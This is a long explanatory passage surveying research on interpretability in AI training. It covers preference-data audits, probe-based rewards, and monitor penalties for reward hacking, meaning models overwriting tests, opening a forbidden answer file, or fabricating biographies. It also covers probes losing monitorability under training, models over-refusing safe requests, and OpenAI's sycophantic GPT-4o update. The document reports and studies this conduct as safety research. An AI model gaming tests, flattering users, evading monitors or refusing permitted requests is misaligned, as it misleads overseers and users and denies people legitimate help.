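These results bear on a long-running debate about whether interpretability can give developers the assurance they want. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is hopeful. Silicon Valley Daily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) reported that when Anthropic invested in the interpretability company Goodfire in April 2025, Amodei said that understanding of AI systems must keep pace with their abilities and called interpretability research one of the best bets for doing so. His argument is more about why developers need interpretability than about whether it will succeed. If models become much more capable and find behavioural tests easier to recognise, developers will want another source of evidence, whether or not one exists yet.

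Sceptics complain that advanced interpretability methods are often no better than simple data analysis. *Methodological disaster zone* discusses this complaint and cites the AxBench benchmark, on which sparse autoencoders did worse than even simple alternatives. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah, who leads much of Anthropic's interpretability work, raising the possibility that a large part of what networks compute is "effectively unobservable dark matter".

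In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, challenged one of the main reasons for pessimism, the belief that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. The standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata's essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that this neuron detects a V shape. It also responds to foxes and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes lower its activity, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

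Cammarata thinks that most neurons that appear to mix meanings have branched out from one meaning to related ones. One neuron in a language model came to respond to "iy", then to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of what the essay calls neuron poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and between 2% and 4% remained unexplained.

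The essay also argues that understanding builds on itself, because each neuron that researchers explain narrows down what its neighbours could be doing. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi quotes Cammarata's conclusion that understanding a whole network may be easier than searching it for one vague concept such as deception. Cammarata calls the most ambitious claim, that this might be most of what interpretability needs, highly speculative.

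In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Comparing this with the 90% for Qwen3-32B exaggerates the progress, because the models are different. For a fairer comparison, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons from GPT-2 XL. The sampling error is only about four points either way, so the improvement is real if the standard for "one main meaning" is sound.

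Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". A vague enough description will fit almost any neuron. A vague description would be much less likely to pass a test that required predicting what a network will do once a neuron is removed, as Hilton and colleagues did with features for buzzsaws in CoinRun.

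Nanda also objects that even accurate descriptions of individual neurons would not show what the network does when several are active together. One neuron might detect pointed objects and another socks, and the combination could in principle be part of a dangerous plan. To rule that out, a team would have to understand the combinations as well as the neurons, and know that it had not missed any that mattered.

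AuditBench gives some support to this objection. The feature for competitive programming formats had a clear and accurate label, but the investigator still didn't discover that the model was writing programs to fit the tests. Making neurons more readable would give investigators more such clues. Someone would still have to turn a clue into a specific suspicion and, as with o3's broken promise, find a situation where the model would behave differently if the suspicion were true.

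## Training experiments: finding and editing what the feedback teaches

The investigators in AuditBench had to search a finished model for a behaviour it already had. A reward designer who trains on preferences can look earlier, because the comparisons are ordinary text that exists before training begins. But nobody has time to read hundreds of thousands of them, and a pattern across the whole dataset may not show up in any single comparison. Several research groups have used sparse autoencoders to find such patterns.

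### What raters' choices have in common

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, describe a preference dataset in three steps. They first pass both answers in each comparison through an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder with 32 features then describes these differences, using about four features per pair. Next, a language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and writes a short description of what distinguishes the answers, such as the use of emojis. A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep it only if its judgements correlate with the feature. Finally, they estimate how the feature relates to raters' choices:

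P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × feature + c × extra words in A))

Here b measures how strongly raters favour the feature when the two answers are equally long. The formula resembles the Bradley–Terry model but uses recognisable features instead of hidden strengths. The method never examines the model that the designer plans to train.

The first two steps are useful even before anyone has rated the answers. Raters can express a preference only about what differs between the two answers, so if both are always formal, the ratings can't show whether people like informality. The raters for two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, had the same instructions. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style and in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment's answers came from one model prompted to express diverse values, and differed more in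 content.

Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table gives some of the effects they found, adjusted for length.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in how often raters chose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
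| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

Arena's users often voted for a model that complied with a harmful request over one that correctly refused, while HH-RLHF's raters preferred the refusals. Developers commonly mix such datasets, and a model trained on both would receive contradictory feedback about when to refuse.

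The sustainability result is harder to interpret. Three-quarters of Community Alignment's raters place themselves in the political centre or on the left, so they probably had nothing against the environment. The examples suggest that they rejected answers mentioning sustainability because it was irrelevant to the question. Each choice was reasonable, but a reward model could learn from them to penalise any mention of sustainability, even where it matters. A designer who notices this can add questions to which sustainability is relevant.

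Agreement with the user raises a similar problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that a larger share of users' claims are valid in HH-RLHF than in Chatbot Arena. When users are usually right, agreeing with them is usually accurate, so the ratings provide less evidence about whether raters want agreement or accuracy.

The features accounted for about two-thirds of a trained reward model's advantage over guessing, so a designer who read every description would still miss some of what a reward model can learn. However, they do seem to capture some of raters' reasons. Where raters had explained their choices, at least one active feature matched the explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. Movva and colleagues note that the features are only correlated with people's choices, though a model can still learn them.

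They then edited the Arena data by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in up to 1,000 comparisons, choosing those where the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the original data preferred the safe answer in 8.9% of safety tests, below the 25% expected from guessing. One trained on the edited data did so in 46.2%, with no clear loss elsewhere. They did not train a language model with this reward model. *SAFER* (2025) uses a similar approach with features from inside a reward model, scoring each comparison on 32 safety-related features and training new reward models on the edited data.

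Interpretability may not be essential for finding such problems. Movva and colleagues cite another team that discovered Arena's unsafe votes by prompting language models and grouping the results. But Movva and colleagues found over 1.5 times as many significant preferences as an earlier method that asks a language model to propose explanations, and the earlier method missed the unsafe votes.

### How a reward changes the mix of answers

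A description of the data is useful only if it predicts what training will do. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tested this by training models on the data they had analysed. They start from the standard objective, which is the average reward minus β times the distance from the starting model. The policy that maximises it is

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

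where x is the prompt, y is an answer, π₀ is the starting model and r is the reward. The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled so that the probabilities add up to one. This is an *exponential tilt*: each answer keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward.

A reward usually reflects several things at once. If it is a sum of separate scores for separate concepts, r₁ + r₂ + …, the factor splits into a product:

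π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r₁ / β) × exp(r₂ / β) × …

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, a fifth use bold text, and the two properties are independent. The designer wants to reward only correctness, but the grader in effect gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0.5 for bold text. With β = 0.5, correctness multiplies an answer's weight by e², or about 7.4, and bold text multiplies it by e, or about 2.7. After training, 88% of answers are correct and 40% use bold text. If the designer subtracts the half point for bold text, the share of correct answers still rises to 88%, but the share with bold text stays at 20%.

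This works so neatly only because correctness and bold text are independent. Suppose instead that 30% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones use bold. Bold text still starts at 20%, but it rises to 28% after the designer removes the half point, because it is more common among the correct answers (the covariance effect that also spread flattery). The designer would have to penalise bold text to keep it at 20%.

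### Searching for what a dataset will teach

Bhalla and colleagues applied this idea to Dolci, an openly available dataset of about 260,000 comparisons. Its creators built it largely with automated rules and AI judges, so most of the results concern automated rather than human feedback. Bhalla and colleagues trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model but aims for the same optimal policy as training with one.

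The researchers got a list of possible concepts from a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features, trained on the activity of the pre-DPO language model. They grouped features that tend to be active together, because single features are often too narrow to describe a behaviour. They then searched the comparisons in two ways.

One way to search is to pick a type of prompt and find which concepts are unusually common in the preferred answers to it. A count across the whole dataset might show that preferred answers contain more refusals, but a designer needs to know whether the refused requests were dangerous or harmless.

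The other search begins with the answers. It groups comparisons by the concepts that appear in either answer, ignoring which answer won, and then calculates

effect = (preferred − rejected, inside the group) − (preferred − rejected, elsewhere)

For example, a refusal concept might appear 30 percentage points less often in preferred answers than in rejected ones within a group about weapons, but only 5 points less often elsewhere, giving an effect of −25 points. Subtracting the second figure removes patterns that affect the whole dataset, such as preferred answers containing more of everything because they are longer. The researchers kept only effects that had the same sign in both halves of the data.

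They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci and compared its answers before and after. Predictions from the search that begins with answers explained about 90% of the variation in how much the concepts changed (R² = 0.9). Predictions from the search that begins with prompts explained 58%, perhaps because some of its groups contained only about 0.1% of the data. These predictions used only the data and could have been wrong, whereas Soubki and colleagues' Price equation would fit any outcome. The test prompts came from Dolci itself, so the figures are weaker evidence about unfamiliar questions.

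The searches also turned up several things a designer would probably not want to teach. In some comparisons, the preferred answer complied with an unsafe request. In others, it flattered people who asked about physics. One person complained that nobody had properly explained what a photon is, and the preferred answer began by assuring them their frustration was justified. Other groups of comparisons encouraged the model to add links to answers on sensitive topics, or to recognise which benchmark a question came from.

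### Four ways to remove a concept

A designer who has found an unwanted concept, such as heavy emoji use, has four ways to stop the feedback from teaching it.

*Filtering* removes the comparisons that favour emojis, or only the emojis themselves, before training.

*Inoculation prompting*, the possible countermeasure to reward-seeking, here means asking for emojis in the prompt during training. The request already makes emojis likely, so training is less likely to make them a general habit. The designer omits the request when people use the model.

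*Steering* works similarly but without words. During training, the designer adds the internal direction for emojis to the model's activity, which again makes emojis likely before any learning takes place. The designer then removes it after training. Steering towards emojis during training leads to fewer of them later, which is slightly surprising because people normally steer a model to get more of a behaviour.

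*Subtracting a concept score* changes the reward directly:

r′ = r − λs

where s measures how strongly an answer shows the concept, according to a probe or a feature, and λ sets the size of the correction. In DPO, this reduces how much the model has to learn from each comparison. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a model that gives the preferred answer an 88% chance of winning needs a gap of 2 between the answers. If the emojis account for 1, training has to supply only the other 1. Reversing the sign of λ strengthens a concept instead. Bhalla and colleagues call this reward shaping, but it is unlike the shaping that Ng, Harada and Russell analysed, which leaves the best policy alone. (Other experiments use a probe as the main reward instead of as a correction.)

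To check that the methods work, the researchers planted traits in the training data for Llama-3.1-8B: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, not taking sides, and mentioning goblins. For 5% of Dolci's prompts, they wrote a new comparison in which the preferred answer showed the trait and the rejected answer was neutral. They also planted the trait in 5% of the example answers that the model imitated before preference training, because preference training has little effect on a trait the model almost never shows.

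The model acquired each trait. After training on the goblin data, it mentioned goblins in half of its answers to a set of reasoning tasks. All four methods reduced the traits, by varying amounts. Filtering individual tokens worked less well for traits such as formality than for goblins, because an answer can be formal throughout without any particular word being responsible. The researchers already knew which traits to look for and had examples of each, so this experiment tested only the removal of known traits.

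### Restoring resistance to jailbreaks

Dolci provided a more realistic test. Training on it made models easier to *jailbreak*, or trick into giving harmful answers with prompts designed to evade their safeguards. The researchers tried to repair this in three models trained on Dolci and in Tulu 3 70B, which was trained on a different set of comparisons. They either dropped the 5% of comparisons that most clearly favored compliance over refusal, or used a refusal score to strengthen refusal. The table shows the average rate of harmful answers across several safety tests.

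| Model | Before preference training | After ordinary preference training | After dropping 5% of comparisons | After strengthening refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 4.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 0.3% |

Accuracy on general tasks hardly changed. Bhalla and colleagues favour the refusal score, which gave the lowest rates of harmful answers in all four models. But ordinary training had raised the share of harmless requests that the models answered from about 90% to between 98% and 100%. Dropping comparisons kept that share at 93% to 98%, while the refusal score cut it to between 80% and 96%, so dropping comparisons may be better for a general-purpose assistant. The figures slightly overstate how well both methods work, because those for the smaller models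 come from the best of several settings.

The other two methods did less well here. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, so the researchers left it out. Steering the preferred answers weakened the internal refusal direction, so adding this direction to the trained model had less effect than before. Steering the rejected answers instead avoided most of this damage.

### Concepts that do not come apart

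In a separate experiment on formatting, the researchers targeted one of five habits at a time: bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal rules and dashes. They could measure the results by searching the answers for the relevant characters. Reducing one habit usually reduced the others, which suggests that many of the probes were detecting decorated text in general. Features from sparse autoencoders were more specific but removed less of the targeted habit, perhaps because several features represent bold text in different contexts.

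Narrow behaviours were even harder to edit. Preference training raised the number of invented links in answers to 100 sensitive questions from 37 to 412, and the best correction reduced it only to 354. Praise for people who asked nonsensical physics questions, rated on a scale of 1 to 7, rose from 1.32 to 2.18, and the best correction lowered it to 1.80. Of the four narrow behaviours the researchers tried to reduce, only the invented links fell by a statistically reliable amount.

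Bhalla and colleagues blame the assumption of independence. Flattery about physics overlaps with flattery in general, with politeness and with ordinary agreement, so the comparisons that teach it are not confined to one group. The model also scored high on general tests of flattery before preference training, and subtracting a flattery score during that training only brought it back to roughly its earlier level. Editing feedback is therefore most promising for a behaviour that the feedback introduces and that a designer can separate from whatever else the feedback teaches.

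### A habit that nobody rewarded

The Diplomacy model that Yan and colleagues studied sent duplicate messages, which earned reward, and wrote duplicate diary entries, which did not. A designer could have predicted the duplicate messages from the reward alone, because each message earned 0.02 points, so fifty were worth as much as capturing a supply centre. Features for the two habits rose and fell together, and a keyword search confirmed that the model had both habits.

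The diary habit may have spread the same way flattery did, if attempts with many duplicate messages also happened to contain duplicate diary entries. Or the rewards may have strengthened a general tendency to repeat actions. A designer would see the duplicate entries in a table of rewarded attempts, but might discover a general tendency to repeat only by watching the model. Yan and colleagues did not test which explanation was right, and the habit appeared in a single training run.

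### Traits that leave no visible sign

Reading the feedback works only if the text contains something a reader would recognise. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) studied a case where it does not. Earlier research on *subliminal learning* had shown that a model can pick up a trait, such as a favourite animal, by imitating number sequences written by another model that has it. Kim and Choi tested whether scores alone could have the same effect.

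The researchers had a small language model, the student, write lists of invented words or of numbers such as 4.27. A judge scored each list. The judge was a copy of the same starting model, made to favour one animal either with an instruction ("You love elephants") or with further training. Each score was the logarithm of the probability that the judge would have written that list, except that any list including the animal's name got the lowest score in its group. The student learned only from its own lists and these scores, over 80 updates.

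Training on such scores changes a model in many ways that have nothing to do with animals. The researchers therefore paired each run with another that had the same starting model and prompts but a judge that favoured a different animal. They calculated

S = ½ × (change in M with the elephant judge − change in M with the tiger judge)

where M is the log-probability of "elephant" minus that of "tiger", averaged over 40 questions about favourite animals. If M rises by 0.10 in one run and 0.03 in the other, S is 0.035.

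Kim and Choi tried 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals, and excluded two because the student broke the rules for lists too often. In 17 of the other 46, the student's preference clearly moved towards the judge's animal. Six of these involved only numbers. The effects were small. A fairly typical S of 0.035 corresponds to a shift from 50% to about 52% if "elephant" and "tiger" were the only possible answers. Only two combinations showed a change in the animals that students actually named, and with so many tests, both could easily be due to chance.

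There is good evidence that the scores caused the shift. In two combinations, the researchers split each score into a part on which both judges agreed and a part on which they differed. When they trained the student on the shared part alone, it changed about as much overall but no longer moved towards the judge's animal. The part on which the judges differed made up only a few per cent of the variation in the scores.

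The researchers could also partly explain the effect. Judges of invented words favoured lists whose letters overlapped with their animal's name, and judges of numbers slightly favoured larger or smaller ones, depending on the animal. These biases mostly remained when the judges were told to hate the animal, so they came largely from the animal's name itself. A search like Bhalla and colleagues' might reveal that a judge prefers larger numbers, but that preference would not suggest elephants. Whether the preference influenced the student depended on which lists happened to be linked to the animal's name inside that particular network.

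Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges told to love being rude, harsh or persuasive. By the end of training, the student had clearly moved towards the judge's trait in four of 12 combinations and away from it in two. The answers the student would choose to describe itself changed by at most about one percentage point.

Developers may still be able to trust some AI judges. The students had only one to two billion parameters, and judges usually give ratings, not the probabilities used here. The trait still spread in two combinations when the researchers kept only the order of the scores, so coarser scores might also transmit it, but the researchers did not test ordinary ratings. They detected no clear transfer in any combination when the judge was a larger model or came from another family. Using a different model as the judge therefore seems a sensible precaution, although a small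 effect may have gone undetected.

A designer can also test a judge before training. Kim and Choi compared how judges with opposite traits scored the student's lists, and calculated whether the lists the judges disagreed about would push the student towards the trait. Among the rude, harsh and persuasive judges, the three combinations where this link was weakest showed no transfer. The test requires access to the student's parameters, and the designer has to name the trait first.

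### Who should read the feedback?

Raters don't need to do any of this. A rater who rejects an irrelevant remark about sustainability has made a good choice, and asking them to consider how a reward model might generalise from it would probably make the choice worse. Raters can help by briefly explaining their choices, so that the designer can check the descriptions against their explanations.

Finding and editing what the feedback teaches is the job of the reward designer, who can see all the comparisons and change them. The designer needs judgement as well as tools to decide whether a preference for bold text or against refusals is a mistake. Designers should also read some of the comparisons behind each description, since people in Yan and colleagues' study often couldn't use descriptions that had looked helpful.

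It is less clear how much a designer needs to know about the model itself. Movva and colleagues found Arena's unsafe votes without examining the model they later trained. Bhalla and colleagues used the model's internal directions to score refusals, but did not compare them with a classifier that uses only the answers, so their results can't show whether using the internal directions helped.

A team that has to vouch for the finished model can't rely on the feedback alone, even if the designer has read it carefully. Reading the comparisons would not have shown how much the model flattered people before preference training, and nothing in the Diplomacy rewards indicated that there were duplicate diary entries.

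## Training experiments: rewarding a model's internal states

Some researchers take the reward from a probe that reads a network's internal activity. Editing the feedback, by contrast, changes which answers a grader prefers, but the grader still sees only text. In these experiments the probe often supplies most of the reward, which goes further than subtracting a concept score from a preference reward. The evidence mainly concerns the reward designer, who chooses the probe, and the team that may later want to check the finished model with a similar one.

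### How a probe's reading becomes a reward

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to train Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to make fewer false claims. Grading its long factual answers was expensive because each contained about 65 claims that someone would have to look up. The researchers therefore had a large set of claims checked once and trained probes to predict the results.

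Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable model with web search, checked nearly five million claims from Gemma's answers and found 23% of them unsupported. Gemma then maintained, corrected or retracted each unsupported claim, and Gemini graded the corrections and retractions. The researchers trained four probes on these labels. One finds claims in a text, and another estimates whether a claim is false. The other two estimate whether a correction or a retraction has dealt with the problem.

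During training, two copies of Gemma run side by side. The *student* is the copy being trained. The other copy is frozen, meaning that its parameters never change, and all the probes read the frozen copy. Each round has five steps:

1. The student writes a long answer.
2. The frozen copy reads the answer, and the probes flag claims they rate at least 70% likely to be false.
3. The student makes 32 attempts at dealing with each flagged claim it is trained on.
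4. The frozen copy reads each attempt, and a probe estimates the probability that it succeeded.
5. That probability, after some adjustments, becomes the reward.

The adjustments cover things the probes did not learn to measure. The frozen copy also judges each attempt in words, so an unreadable attempt gets −0.2 and a vague one gets 0. Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so a retraction earns only

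0.65 × (p − λ)

where p is the probe's estimate and λ rises whenever retractions make up more than 40% of the attempts. If p is 0.8 and λ is 0.1, a good correction earns 0.8 and a retraction earns about 0.46.

### What the probe rewards taught

Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer false claims, but this figure is for the whole system, not just the trained model. The probes keep flagging claims after training, and the best of 32 corrections goes into the answer. The original model also did much better with the probes running.

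| System | Reduction in false claims |
|---|---|
| Original model, with probes flagging its claims | about 31% |
| Model trained to imitate examples from the probes' data, with probes | 39% |
| Model trained on probe rewards, with probes | 58% |
| Model trained on probe rewards, writing alone | 10% |

Much of the benefit comes from putting corrections into an answer, which makes the model more careful in the rest of it. The 10% figure better isolates what the rewards taught. This improvement is slightly surprising because the rewards scored only the corrections and retractions, not the ordinary answers that became more accurate. Imitation produced no such improvement.

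The probes were much better than Gemma's own ratings at identifying good answers. When the researchers drew 256 attempts from the untrained model and used the probes to choose one, the chosen attempt dealt with the false claim 34% of the time. When they used Gemma's 1-to-10 ratings of the same attempts instead, the figure was 22%. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's ratings made the model less accurate. Gemma's internal activity evidently contained information about its mistakes that its ratings did not.

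Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,818. Having Gemini grade every attempt would have cost at least $344,064 in search fees, about ninety times as much. The $3,818 excludes the labels used to train the probes, which would have cost roughly $60,000 at the same search price, assuming one search per request. With the labels included, grading with Gemini would have cost about five times as much as using the probes on a first run. Later runs could reuse the probes.

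The rewards also taught the model to give up true claims when the probes wrongly flagged them. The original model kept such claims between 29% and 44% of the time, but the trained model almost never did. The rewards gave points for correcting and retracting claims, and none for being right in the first place. More than one flag in ten was a false alarm, which is often enough for this problem to matter, although the 58% figure already counts the resulting errors. A reward designer could have predicted the problem from the reward rules without reading the model's internal activity.

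### Checking the probes afterwards

Prasad and colleagues then ran the reward probes on the student's own activity instead of the frozen copy's. With either network, the attempts the probes selected dealt with about 55% of the correctly flagged false claims. The two probes that flag claims had never supplied a reward, so they provided a separate check. They caught 62% of the false claims in the original model's answers and 61% in the student's. The student also made as many claims per answer as before, so saying less does not by itself explain its improved accuracy.

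These are good signs, but Gemini both supplied the labels for the probes and graded the final results, so any mistake it makes consistently would be hard to detect. The researchers checked over 500 examples by hand to reduce this risk.

The reward depended only on what happened inside the frozen copy as it read the student's text, so two students with different motives would earn the same reward for the same words. The experiment is strong evidence that probes can grade accurately using little compute, but it does not test whether rewards can change a model's hidden reasons for what it does.

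### The dispute over training on internal readings

Supporters of training on internal states mainly want to reach the reasons behind a model's behaviour. Neel Nanda argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that some goals may be easier to specify in terms of a model's internals, such as doing something for the right reasons, or behaving well for some reason other than being watched. Human scorers cannot tell whether a model meets these goals if its behaviour is the same either way. Nanda adds that all training optimises some imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow this for behaviour but forbid it for internal activity.

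*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for the supporters. The researchers studied preference training that made OLMo 3, an openly available model, more likely to abandon its answer when a user objected. An AI judge found flattery in fewer than 1% of the training examples, and more often in rejected answers than in preferred ones. Removing suspicious comparisons barely helped. The researchers then penalized the model for letting an internal direction for flattery influence which answer it preferred. With this penalty, the model abandoned its answers about as often as it had before preference training, and it kept the other benefits of that training. Raters could hardly have achieved this, because they would have found almost no flattery to mark down. But the researchers first had to suspect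 flattery and build examples of it to find the direction.

Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on interpretability "the most forbidden technique" and argues that developers should train only on a model's final output. The worry is that training a model against a reading of its internal states may destroy that reading's value as evidence, leaving trainers with less understanding of the model than before. Even Byrnes, who favours basing rewards on thoughts in brain-like systems, accepts this objection for language models (*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, 2026).

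A commenter on Nanda's post objected that training on a model's internal activity leaves a team with nothing further to check, whereas a team that trains on behaviour can still examine the model's written reasoning and then its internal activity. Nanda replied that interpretability is many tools, which need not all fail together, and that nobody had yet shown it to be a dependable way of auditing models. At the time, Nanda did not trust any existing lie detector.

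If probes are too unreliable for an audit, developers lose less by training on them, but they also have less reason to expect the probes to provide good rewards. The dispute therefore depends on which probe readings stay reliable under which kinds of training, and researchers can measure this.

### Penalties for cheating

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested penalties on a four-billion-parameter model that could cheat by overwriting the tests in programming, agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis in medical chat, or inventing facts in biographies. Simple penalties, triggered by a probe or an AI judge, mostly failed. Most programming runs still ended in cheating, and performance was well below that of a model trained without the opportunity to cheat.

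Better-designed interventions helped on the other two tasks. In medical chat, the probe version cut cheating by 22 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole, but lowered performance by about one point. The judge version did equally well without lowering performance. In biographies, the probe version cut fabrication by only 9 points, while the judge version cut it by 86. Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully stopped cheating without affecting performance.

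Fel and colleagues got much better results in a simpler setting. Their model had to combine numbers to reach a target, and the target was in a file it had been told not to open. Ordinary rewards raised the share of attempts in which the model opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. When the researchers subtracted a probe's score from the reward, the model almost stopped opening the file and solved 96% to 98% of the problems honestly. The effect carried over to chess, which the model had not trained on. It opened a similar forbidden file in at most 0.4% of attempts at chess puzzles, compared with 30% before training.

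The difficulty of the honest solution probably matters, though the two studies used different models and probes, so the comparison is loose. In the number game, the target was always the lowest number in a range given in the prompt, so the model could easily solve it honestly once it noticed the pattern. In the programming task, the model could initially solve only about 20% of the problems. When Wong and colleagues used easier ones, the share of unmonitored runs that ended in cheating fell from 100% to 60%. Nanda likewise expects such methods to work best when the model has an acceptable alternative, and Goodfire, the company behind both *Features as Rewards* and the number game, advises designers not to work against what the model is learning from the rest of its training.

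### Frozen copies and updated probes

One proposed compromise is to use the probe's score only as a reward, instead of putting it directly into the training objective, where each update adjusts the model's internal activity to lower the score. Both methods stopped the cheating in the number game. But the direct method reduced the original probe's accuracy at recognising forbidden actions from 98% to 57%, while the others reduced it only to between 87% and 90%. A newly trained probe reached 97% or 98% in every case.

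Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, used the direct method and tested a different compromise, repeatedly retraining the probe as the model changed. With fixed probes, harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. With updated probes, it fell much further, and another model's score on a test of honesty under pressure rose from 0.47 to as much as 0.75. New probes could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty about as well as before training.

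Nanda is more worried about updated probes than fixed ones, and expects repeated updating to eventually make a model hard to probe at all. Libon and colleagues' results are evidence against this for training runs of the length they tried, but they don't show what would happen under much heavier training.

Fel and colleagues compared this method with rewards from a frozen copy. The table gives their results for one small model, Mistral 7B. The last column is the chance that the original probe ranks a harmful answer above a safe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

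| Training | Harmfulness | Safe requests answered | Original probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Direct method, updated probe | 0.16 | 98% | 0.64 |
| Reward read from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |

Using the frozen copy produced the safest model and kept the original probe working, but the model refused a fifth of the safe requests. The researchers had required at least 80% of safe requests to be answered when choosing which version of each model to report. They ran each setting only once. With longer training, the answers turned into moralising passages and repeated refusals.

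Libon and colleagues' models, by contrast, often gave useless answers. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, explaining that a "bomb" can be a delicious dish. Many other answers were disrupted text, and at most 1% were explicit refusals. A probe for harmfulness can help a designer identify harmless answers, but it doesn't measure their quality.

The choice of training algorithm may also matter. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) found that toxicity remained detectable after preference training with a probe, but training on example answers did not have this advantage. Using several probes at once helped only slightly.

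### Readings kept out of training

Critics would be more comfortable if developers reserved some readings of the model's internal states for later checks. The probes that flagged claims in *Features as Rewards* were *held-out readings* of this kind, and they worked almost as well after training as before. This result is encouraging, but the probes measured something closely related to the reward, and the model had changed only modestly.

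Standards for a successful check also vary. Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels of monitoring. At the first four, the team detects the concept inside the trained model with the original probe, a new probe of the same kind, a more complex probe, or a probe on a different layer. At the fifth, a separate model reads the text, so a successful check doesn't show whether the concept is still readable inside the trained model. In their language-model experiments, a new simple probe was generally enough.

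However, training a new probe requires labeled examples. Researchers had plenty of examples of harmful answers and forbidden file access, but a team looking for a motive it has never seen a model act on would have no examples to use.

A probe can stop working even if it is kept out of training. *The Probe Went Silent* (bigsnarfdude, 2026), a blogger's account of research at FAR.AI, reports that deception probes went from nearly perfect to worse than guessing during ordinary training that never used them. A team training a model therefore has to retest a held-out probe on labelled examples before relying on it. The team also must not keep rerunning training until the probe gives a reassuring result, because the result would then influence which model is selected.

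### What a trainer needs to know first

These trainers needed trustworthy labels, but none of them had to understand the mechanism behind the property they were rewarding. Prasad and colleagues used probes to train their model to correct itself, though they say the mechanisms behind its changes are still unclear.

The designer needs to know how accurate the probe is on the kind of text the model will produce during training, and whether it is calibrated, meaning that attempts it scores at 0.8 succeed about 80% of the time. The designer also needs to know which network the probe reads. Reading a frozen copy of the model is safer for later monitoring, but the probe can then score only the text. To reward the model's reasons, the designer has to probe the model being trained, which makes the readings more likely to become unreliable.

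Predicting what the reward will teach takes more than understanding the probe. The designer should work out how a model could score highly while being useless, as with the fajitas, and whether the reward gives any credit for leaving a correct answer alone. It also helps to know whether the model can already sometimes do the task honestly. The designer can learn all of this before training from sample answers and the reward rules.

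A team that has to vouch for the model also needs at least one reading that played no part in the reward, and evidence from after training that this reading still detects known cases. If the team cannot get that evidence, it should treat a low probe score as a sign that training met its target, and look elsewhere for evidence that the model is safe.

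## Reports from laboratories on training their own models

A laboratory that trains a model for the public both designs the rewards and vouches for the result, and its customers may act as raters without realising it. The laboratories' accounts show what the trainers knew during training and what they found out only later.

### An update that flattered people

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model available in ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was noticeably more *sycophantic*. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Four days later, OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

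In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained what had gone wrong with its April update to ChatGPT. The company trains its models by scoring answers on several things, such as whether they are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them, and the weights it gives these scores shape the model. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

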